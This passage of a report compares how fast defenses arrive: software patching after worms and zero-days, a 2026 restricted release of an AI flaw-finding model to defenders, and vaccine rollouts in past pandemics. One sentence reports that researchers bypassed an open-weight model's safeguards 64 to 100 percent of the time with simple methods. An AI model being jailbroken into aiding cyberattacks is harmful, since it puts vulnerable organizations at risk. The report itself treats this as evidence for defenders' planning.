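Faster patching would have helped in both cases, but a worm can spread widely among the computers that are still unpatched. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable computers are patched every 43 days. After 59 days, the gap between the patch and WannaCry, 39 percent would still be vulnerable. After 185 days, the gap for Slammer, 5 percent would be, or about 50,000 out of an initial million.

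### How long zero-days stay secret

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured how long attackers use a flaw before the public learns of it. They searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec antivirus software for files that exploited known flaws, and checked whether those files had appeared before the flaws became public. They found 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously recognized as zero-days. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Publishing a flaw is necessary to get people to patch it, but it can also increase attacks in the short run. In this study, the number of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure.

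For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) of RAND studied more than 200 exploits from a private group's stock, dating from 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit and the flaw behind it survived for 6.9 years after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stock.

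The two averages differ so much mainly because Bilge and Dumitras counted from the first attack they could trace, while Ablon and Bogart counted from discovery, whether or not anyone attacked. A rarely used exploit is hard to notice. The 6.9-year average may also be high for flaws in general, because a group that depends on secrets has good reason to look for flaws that others will miss.

Both samples are small and old, and they describe flaws that people found largely without modern AI. Still, the 5.7 percent is relevant to the model in which attackers and defenders search the same program. It suggests that the two sides seldom found the same flaws, so when a defender fixed a flaw, it was usually not one the attacker had found.

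### Why the internet kept working

Attackers ignore most flaws. Software makers and researchers published roughly 29,000 in 2023, and Mandiant tracked attacks on 138 of them, or about one in 200. Mandiant doesn't see every attack, but Help Net Security reports that even among the 2023 flaws with a published exploit or a demonstration of one, 72 percent had no known attacks.

How hard a flaw is to exploit explains some of this. Attackers quickly used a flaw in a payment plugin for WordPress, a program for building websites, because they could automate the attack. A flaw in Fortinet network equipment received immediate attention and had public exploits, but attackers took much longer to use it because they had to get past several layers of protection that a typical target already had. When attackers use a flaw, they usually reach few organizations. Kenna Security found that only 6 percent of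 the exploits in its sample turned up at more than 1 percent of organizations.

Attackers' motives also limit the damage. A criminal who wants a ransom needs a victim who can still pay, and a spy needs the victim's network to keep running. Of the groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, 41 percent sought money, down from 55 percent a year earlier, while the share of espionage groups doubled to 16 percent. Spies use most zero-days. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 in 2025 and linked nine to groups seeking money. They linked more to companies that sell spyware, or to those companies' customers, than to states' own espionage groups. People with such expensive tools tend to use them on selected targets, because a flaw that is exploited widely gets discovered and patched.

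Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before defenders can patch it. In August 2025, criminals began using a flaw in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch was available, and in late September they sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organizations. They threatened to publish stolen data, which backups can't prevent.

Backups have been the main fallback when attackers encrypt or delete data. Segmentation, or dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, keeps the loss small enough for backups to cover. Ransomware groups have responded by attacking the backups. Help Net Security describes a case in which they took over the servers that managed a victim's backups and wiped millions of stored items from the cloud. They also leave defenders less time to intervene. Often one group breaks in and hands access to another, which does the damage. The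 median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

An attacker who doesn't want money has no reason to let the victim recover. In June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released the worm NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the data back. NotPetya used the same Windows flaw as WannaCry and also stole passwords, so it could spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

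Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the shipping company Maersk, one of the victims, had backups of most of its servers but not of the ones that kept track of its users and their access rights. Maersk had about 150 of these, each meant as a copy of the others, and the worm wiped all but one. The remaining server was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack.

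## Did defenders who got powerful AI first use the head start?

In most of the cases so far, attackers knew of a flaw before defenders did. In April 2026, Anthropic gave some defenders a head start. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and turn them into working attacks without human help, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first. This restricted release was the first large test of what Toner calls the adaptation buffer.

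Toner distinguishes two goals a government may have. One is to monitor the most capable AI models at any given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. The other is to restrict a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice break into a power grid. The second goal gets harder each year, because what once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect.

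She therefore advises against trying to keep a given capability from criminals forever. The buffer lasts from when people can clearly foresee the capability until it is widely available. For cybersecurity, she suggests using that time to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their practices, to build the best models into defensive products, and to plan for recovery from large attacks. The first and third of these need no AI. She also warns that a buffer can end early, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

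### How long was the head start?

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, June 2026) put the usual gap between the best models and downloadable ones at about eight months. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the gap was only about three months on December 3. His figure comes from general benchmarks rather than hacking tests. He also compared downloadable models with closed ones that the public can already use, so his figure leaves out any months when a company limits a model to selected users. Those months are a large part of the head start for defenders with early access.

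Mythos Preview's lead lasted between four and five months, from Anthropic's announcement on April 7 to August, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple methods. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about its model. But a US government testing center had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable downloadable model for cyber operations. A company can close a customer's account, but it can't cut off people who have already downloaded a model, as Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack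 Risk* (2026) points out.

The head start applied only to attacks that needed a model as good as Mythos Preview, and criminals were already getting useful help from other models. On May 11, a month into the head start, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered. SiliconANGLE also reports that the software's maker has since released a patch.

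The end of the head start did not bring an obvious disaster. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used, and intruders sometimes stay in a network unnoticed for more than a year.

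### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted-access program Project Glasswing. Ee and Kraprayoon had proposed something similar in May 2025: a small coalition of AI developers and "keystone defenders", such as Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three joined Glasswing. Such organizations are chosen because many others run their code, so a single repair can protect many users.

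About 50 partners had access at the start, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of May 22. After one month, most had each found hundreds of flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Together, the partners had found more than ten thousand. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

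Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Anthropic or an outside security firm first had to reproduce each problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already existed, and write a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then had to design and test a patch, and users had to install it. By May 22, most of the serious findings were still near the start of this process.

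| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview rated them high or critical | 6,202 |
| Human reviewers had checked them | 1,752 |
| Reviewers agreed that they were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported them to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers without a human check because the maintainers preferred this. One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. It would have let an attacker pass off a fake bank website as genuine.

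Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were recent, and the usual deadline was 90 days. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly because other people had been sending them large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out the slow cases, which had not been patched yet.

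### How many flaws did maintainers fix?

The most damaging figure for Glasswing comes from Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who went through Anthropic's public list of its open-source findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixed flaws in early September out of 26,153 findings, or 0.8 percent. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

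The maintainers' fix rate should be calculated from the roughly 2,500 findings that had reached them, not all 26,153, most of which were candidates that no human had checked. Maintainers had fixed about 8 percent of those 2,500 by the list's count and 17 percent by the dashboard's. The biggest delay at that point was in checking and reporting findings, before any maintainer could start work.

By November the findings had grown to 37,966, but the list showed only 217 as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this a staggering failure, noting that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. However, the list seems to be badly out of date. VulnCheck had tracked 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic, twice the number listed as fixed. A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says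 It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 across 680 projects.

In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By November, about six months later, the patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,450. Maintainers patched 80 to 100 flaws a month over this period. At that rate, they would need about four years to clear the November backlog alone. The true backlog may well be smaller, since some fixes go unannounced and VulnCheck suspects that an error on the list inflates the number of reported flaws. Even so, maintainers were falling behind when the head start ended.

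Critics also doubt how many of the findings are real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them by November 2 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. By August 26, they had examined 5,008 and confirmed 4,576, or 91.4 percent. Confirmed findings thus rose by 1,433 while reviewed findings rose by only 1,368, which is impossible unless Anthropic reclassified some earlier findings or changed how it counts. The apparent improvement in the confirmation rate therefore deserves some suspicion.

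The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were much worse. Of the first five flaws that Mythos Preview reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was real. Anthropic later started a service called OSS Scanner, which sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up for it. By November, curl's maintainers had published 34 of its reports. They had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet judged the other nine. These reports had not gone through human review, so they don't contradict the 94 percent. They do suggest that human reviewers had been doing a lot of work, which now falls to the maintainers.

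Claude and the maintainers also disagree about severity. Among the flaws that both rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The independent reviewers in May had agreed with Claude about 62 percent of the time. So perhaps half to two thirds of the flaws that Claude rates as serious really are. Inflated ratings are harmful because a maintainer with 50 reports marked urgent still has to work out which ones to fix first.

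Only two of the 442 published flaws are known to have led to attacks. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were of little use to attackers. That may be right, but the number would also be low if Glasswing were working well, because attackers have less reason to use a flaw once most of their targets have the fix. The most dangerous findings may also not have been published yet.

### Why the backlog became more dangerous

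Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates on Anthropic's list rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck thinks that other people found many of these flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, announced that from January Anthropic would give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before making it public, and 45 days for other flaws. The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, which Anthropic no longer believes.

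This is a large change from the RAND sample of 2002 to 2016, in which outsiders seldom found the same flaws. More overlap helps defenders who fix what they find, but it hurts projects with a long backlog, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 can probably find many of the flaws still waiting for a patch.

Shorter deadlines press maintainers to act without giving them more time to work. Anthropic says it will include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and will agree on a pace with a project before sending many findings. It will also allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. The old deadline was already hard to meet. In November, some serious flaws that Anthropic had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days.

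### Companies that repaired their own code

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product with a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

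The counts cover different kinds of problems, but the contrast with 629 patches across 680 open-source projects is clear. A company that searches its own code doesn't have to persuade a stranger that the flaw is real. Unlike volunteers, it can also pay people to write the patch and move them from other work if there are too many flaws.

Outsiders can't see most of what Glasswing's partners did. VulnCheck can count only the open-source findings, because flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch never appear on the public list (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). In October, Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times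 higher. It didn't say how many the partners had fixed, so what may be the program's greatest success is also the hardest part to check.

Customers also have to install a patch before it protects them. They were slow at this before 2026, and the organizations that struggle most were not in the program. Ee and Kraprayoon call these "trailing-edge organizations", such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. They have old systems and few security staff, and they cannot simply shut down for repairs. A powerful model would not help them much without people who know how to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that fit their work, and send engineers who can install them. One US agency is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment.

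Access widened over the summer and fall. Anthropic took on more partners in June, as Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*. On October 6, the company expanded a program that lets vetted security teams use its models with fewer restrictions. By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3.

### A year with 100,000 flaws

Glasswing accounts for a small part of a much larger rise in published software flaws. Researchers and companies had published more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by November 13, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. VulnCheck credits most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), but it attributes only about half a percent of the total to Anthropic.

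Each of these flaws may need a patch, and installing patches in a hurry is risky. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly release in July and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Reporters linked the outages to hurried patching, though nobody has shown that patches caused all of them. A faulty CrowdStrike update had already disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Having AI write the patches doesn't remove the problem, since the security companies 1Password and Veracode have shown that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws.

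The pressure may be easing in places. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in November that he saw signs the flood of patches had peaked.

Attacks have increased too, though by less than discoveries. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the number of flaws published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

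| Flaws exploited per month, on average | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws that already had a patch | 2.5 | 7 |
| All | 10.5 | 18 |

The first and last rows are from *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), and the middle row is the difference between them. Attacks on flaws that already had a patch nearly tripled and made up most of the increase. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study new patches, which is easier than discovering a new flaw. An AI agent working for defenders found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. In February, one group exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more groups followed within a week.

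Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, the month GLM-5.3 came out, but that is weak evidence that the model caused the increase. Monthly counts vary a lot, and attackers had the model for at most part of the month.

VulnCheck counts exploited flaws more broadly than Google does and finds that their share has stayed at about 1.4 percent. A constant share still means more exploited flaws when the total rises, since 1.4 percent of 48,000 flaws is about 670 and 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400. The US government's list of exploited flaws has also grown faster. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by November 27, 45 percent more than its figure for 2025. All three counts rose in a year when some of the best-equipped defenders had a head start. They might have risen further without Glasswing, but we can't observe what would have happened.

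### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned against expecting a single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. He looked separately at several parts of cyber conflict, including how organizations harden their systems and what motivates attackers, and found that AI could help either side. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. AI made finding flaws much easier for everyone, and whether that helped a given defender depended largely on how fast it could repair its software and install the patches.

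*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* deals with organizations that are slow at both. Many of them have survived with old software because human attackers are scarce and had more profitable targets. The paper argues that AI weakens this protection by making attacks cheap enough that small, obscure organizations become worth attacking, and by letting attackers start sooner after a flaw becomes public. A slow organization that becomes as good as today's best defenders may therefore still be too slow. The paper came out before Mythos Preview, and Google's figures support its prediction about faster attacks better than its prediction about small organizations. Attackers exploited more flaws that already had patches, but a count of exploited flaws does not show how many small organizations they hit.

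The contests in *Cybersecurity AI* showed no significant difference between the success rates of AI defenders and AI attackers when defenders had to keep their services running. The attackers got into the other side's machines in 28 percent of cases. The defenders successfully patched their own machines in 54 percent, but some of those patches broke the service they were meant to protect. The defenders' rate fell to 24 percent when a patch counted only if the service kept running, and to 15 percent when they also had to keep out every intruder.

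The drop from 54 to 24 percent is probably the most useful result for judging 2026. More than half of the successful patches failed to keep everything else working, which is what matters most to a bank or a hospital. There were only 23 small contests, and the agents were weaker than those of 2026, so the exact percentages will be out of date. But organizations still have a good reason to take the time to check each patch before installing it.

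### Two early warnings

In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready, so defenders lost part of their head start. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This countermeasure was crude, but they could use it at once, without a patch.

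Within five days of the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation by then. That is a good early result for such a widespread flaw, especially since the decoy attacks showed that at least some attackers had a working exploit. But five days is too short to rule out undetected intrusions, and the websites slowest to update would still have been vulnerable long afterwards.

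The second warning came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They told the US government first. They say the public faces no immediate threat and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

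Defenders had a countermeasure before the warning this time, which they did not have with PHP, but it is much harder to deploy. A website's owner can install a PHP update in minutes. A change of cryptography affects browsers, servers, payment systems and devices that may have no way to receive updates, and both ends of a connection have to support the new method. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as the target for moving its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, and on December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed theirs up immediately.

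Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they briefed knows how long this head start will last. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could too. If downloadable models stay six to seven months behind, they might be able to find the same weaknesses around the middle of 2027, or somewhat later because Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models. Some losses could also be permanent. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of private data, switching to a new standard will protect messages sent afterwards, but not encrypted messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

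## How fast have vaccines and other countermeasures reached people in pandemics?

Vaccines usually take much longer to reach people than software patches do, because researchers have to test them on thousands of people, manufacturers have to make the doses, and health workers have to inject people one at a time. The first COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease.

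### The COVID-19 timeline

| Event | Date | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the genome of the virus | January 11, 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | January 13, 2020 | 2 |
| The first volunteer receives it | March 16, 2020 | 65 |
| Moderna and Pfizer begin their large final trials | July 27, 2020 | 198 |
| Britain authorizes Pfizer's vaccine | December 2, 2020 | 326 |
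| A patient receives the first dose outside a trial | December 8, 2020 | 332 |
| 56 percent of the world's people have had a dose | December 8, 2021 | 697 |

Designing a Covid-19 vaccine took two days, partly because scientists had already studied related coronaviruses. Trials in people took about 260 days. Distribution took longest. A year after the first dose outside a trial, 44 percent of the world's people still hadn't had a dose.

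The stages overlapped, which saved a lot of time. Governments paid companies to start making doses before the trials finished, so vaccination could begin six days after authorization.

How long people waited depended heavily on where they lived. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that by December 8, 2021, 69 percent of people in high-income countries had completed their first course of vaccination. The share was 50 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 30 percent in lower-middle-income countries and under 4 percent in low-income countries. COVAX, a program set up to share vaccines fairly, had aimed for 20 percent in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization had aimed for 40 percent in every country. Many countries missed both targets. Some governments had bought up much of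 the supply, companies did not deliver everything they had promised COVAX, some doses arrived shortly before they expired, and some people didn't want the vaccine.

Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, out of 31.4 million that would otherwise have occurred. They use *excess deaths*, the number above normal for the time of year, because many countries register deaths poorly. Using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths, they get 14.4 million. Both estimates may be too high, because the model assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without a vaccine, when they would probably have been more careful.

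The same model implies that about 6.4 million people died before vaccination began and 11.6 million died in its first year, so nearly two thirds of the deaths up to December 2021 came after a working vaccine was in use somewhere. Measuring the defense lag only up to the date of authorization would leave out most of these deaths.

### What if vaccination had started 232 days earlier?

In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organization that funds vaccine development, proposed the 100 Days Mission, a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, estimated how many deaths meeting this goal could have prevented in the COVID-19 pandemic.

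The researchers' model divides each country's people into groups, such as susceptible, infectious and recovered, and moves them between groups as the epidemic proceeds. For 180 countries and territories, the researchers used excess deaths to estimate how easily the virus would have spread at each point in time if no one had been immune. They then simulated the pandemic with vaccination starting 232 days earlier in each country and continuing at its real pace. The first country would have started on April 20, 2020, 100 days after the virus's genome became public.

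| Deaths prevented by the end of 2021, in millions | Same restrictions as in reality | Restrictions lifted sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination 232 days earlier | 8.33 | 5.76 |
| Also no shortages and stronger health systems | 11.01 | 9.20 |

The 8.33 million deaths are 57 percent of all excess deaths in the period. In the right-hand column, governments lift their restrictions over two months, starting once 80 percent of adults have had the vaccine in high-income countries, and once 80 percent of people over 60 have had it in other countries. In the first row, this would have spared each country an average of 70 days of restrictions but saved about 2.6 million fewer lives. Few governments would have kept every restriction in place after vaccinating most of their older people, so 5.76 million is probably more realistic.

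More than half of the 8.33 million deaths were in lower-middle-income countries. In India and elsewhere, the delta variant caused a large wave in 2021 before most people were vaccinated. High-income countries would have saved fewer lives (1.33 million) because their actual vaccination campaigns had already prevented most of the deaths that a vaccine could prevent.

Barnsley and colleagues left out China because the pandemic began there and its population would have strongly influenced the total. They favor the early vaccine by assuming that it works as well as the real ones and that companies can produce as many doses in the spring of 2020 as they did the following winter. They also assume that the same variants appear on the same dates, although earlier vaccination could have slowed the virus's evolution or sped up the spread of variants that evade immunity. CEPI paid for the study, though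 the researchers had full freedom in designing it. But even half the estimate would be several million lives.

Even this vaccine would have come too late to prevent the first waves in northern Italy and New York, which had peaked by April 20, 2020.

### What a few weeks were worth in 2009

The 2009 influenza pandemic was much milder than COVID-19, and manufacturers already knew how to make influenza vaccines. The United States declared an emergency on April 26, approved vaccines in mid-September and began vaccinating in October. Production yields were lower than expected, so the first deliveries were 25 to 50 percent of what officials had projected. The main wave of infections peaked in late October and early November.

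*Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010* (Borse, Shrestha and colleagues, 2013) estimated that without the vaccine, about 62 million Americans would have fallen ill and nearly 13,000 would have died. It estimated that the program prevented about 1 million of these cases, or 1.7 percent, and about 300 of the deaths. The researchers then modeled an earlier start to the program, with the same number of doses per week.

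| Start of vaccination | Cases prevented | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Actual start | 1.03 million | |
| 1 week earlier | 1.30 million | 27% |
| 2 weeks earlier | 1.63 million | 59% |
| 4 weeks earlier | 2.42 million | 135% |
| 8 weeks earlier | 4.18 million | 306% |

The gain is large because a dose prevents an illness only if the person would otherwise have been infected after protection develops, which takes about two weeks. At the end of October, near the peak, only the 6.5 million people who had received a dose by October 17, about 2 percent of the population, could have been protected. Another 73 million people received their first dose after that date, many of them when most of the wave had passed. An earlier start moves all of these doses to a time when more infections are still to come.

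The percentages exaggerate the effect of an earlier start because the actual program prevented so few cases. Starting one week earlier would have prevented about 270,000 more cases, and the gain from each additional week levels off at about 440,000 by the sixth. Even a program that started eight weeks earlier would have prevented only about 7 percent of all cases. However, Borse and colleagues counted only the people whom the vaccine protected directly. People who avoid infection also don't infect others, so an earlier start would probably have helped more than the table shows.

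*Effect of Vaccines and Antivirals during the Major 2009 A(H1N1) Pandemic Wave* (de Blasio, Iversen and Scalia Tomba, 2012), a study of Norway, includes this indirect effect. Norway had arranged to receive some of its supplier's first doses, and it vaccinated 40 percent of its people, compared with 27 percent in the United States. Its vaccine contained an *adjuvant*, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, so each dose needed less of the material that was slow to produce. But vaccination began only two weeks before infections peaked. The study estimates that vaccines and antiviral drugs together prevented 11 to 12 percent of cases, with the vaccine accounting for about three quarters of that. Vaccination would have halved the number of cases if it had begun six weeks earlier, and would have had almost no effect if it had begun two weeks later than it did.

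The doubling time explains much of this difference. Cases doubled about every ten days as the Norwegian wave built up, though the uncertainty range for this estimate is wide. At that rate, infections double about four times in six weeks, so a campaign that started six weeks earlier would have begun with roughly a sixteenth as many infections.

In *A Perspective on Multiple Waves of Influenza Pandemics*, Mummert, Weiss and colleagues (2013) built five models, each with a different explanation for why the United States had two waves of influenza in 2009. In four of them, starting vaccination before October could have eliminated the second wave, but increasing the vaccine supply from October onward could not have.

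### Vaccines that were ready beforehand

Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus, a deadly relative of Ebola, in September 2024 and began vaccinating health workers within 10 days. No Marburg vaccine had been approved, but the Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American nonprofit, already had a candidate in clinical trials. It supplied more than 2,700 doses, enough to protect hospital staff but not the population of a city. The outbreak ended that December with 66 known cases and 15 deaths. Rwanda also isolated patients and traced their contacts, so it is hard to tell how much the vaccine contributed.

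Earlier work also helped during the mpox outbreak in central and eastern Africa that year. Vaccines for adults already existed, and regulators authorized one for children within 100 days of the emergency declaration.

Kim, Sabet-Azad and colleagues (2025), who work for CEPI, estimate in *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* how long developers would need to reach emergency authorization under current practices.

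| What developers have at the start | Days to emergency authorization |
|---|---|
| A candidate with a known dose and safety record | 100 |
| A promising candidate with little safety data | At least 150–180 |
| No candidate for this or a related pathogen | At least 200–230 |

In the first case, developers adapt the candidate and go straight to a large trial. In the second, they first need a smaller trial to find a safe dose, and in the third they must also design the vaccine and test it in animals. CEPI therefore wants a library of candidates for each family of viruses likely to cause a pandemic. It also wants developers to use *platforms*, production methods that stay largely the same from one vaccine to the next, such as Moderna's messenger RNA. Regulators already know how the platform behaves, and workers have practice with it.

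A library can hold only what researchers have managed to invent, and HIV still has no vaccine after four decades of work.

### The 100 Days Mission in 2026

On May 15, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease. A licensed vaccine, Ervebo, protects against the better-known Zaire virus, but Bundibugyo had no approved vaccine. The outbreak tested how fast the world can respond to a relative of a familiar virus.

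The early stages of the response to the Bundibugyo emergency went quickly. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that WHO declared an international emergency 12 days after receiving the first case reports, compared with 138 days in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. CEPI signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of a University of Oxford vaccine. The first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in West Africa.

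On day 100, there was still no approved vaccine. In October, researchers began the Tumaini trial to test whether Ervebo also protects against Bundibugyo. The Oxford vaccine joined the trial on November 30, 199 days after the country declared the outbreak and about four months after the first volunteers received it. It was the first vaccine designed for this virus to enter an efficacy trial. By Kim and colleagues' estimates, a virus with such a well-studied relative might have had an authorized vaccine by day 180.

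Meanwhile the outbreak grew into the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by September 13. Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026) reports 12,366 cases and 6,082 deaths by November 29.

Manufacturing does not seem to be the main obstacle for now. The Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That is about 50 for every confirmed case. The trial offers the vaccine to contacts of confirmed patients, so health workers must first find the patients and then their contacts. Lurie and Kelland wrote in August that surveillance and contact tracing were far too weak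 to support an effective vaccination campaign. Licensing and legal liability could also delay a vaccine that works. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) recommends settling these issues during the trials.

Money is short as well. In August, CEPI needed $128 million in emergency funding to keep its Bundibugyo program on schedule. In September, Norway pledged $106 million and Britain up to $134 million for all of CEPI's work from 2027 to 2031, according to CEPI (2026). The two pledges together come to at most $48 million a year. By comparison, WHO estimated that the world spent $99 billion on COVID-19 vaccinations in 2021.

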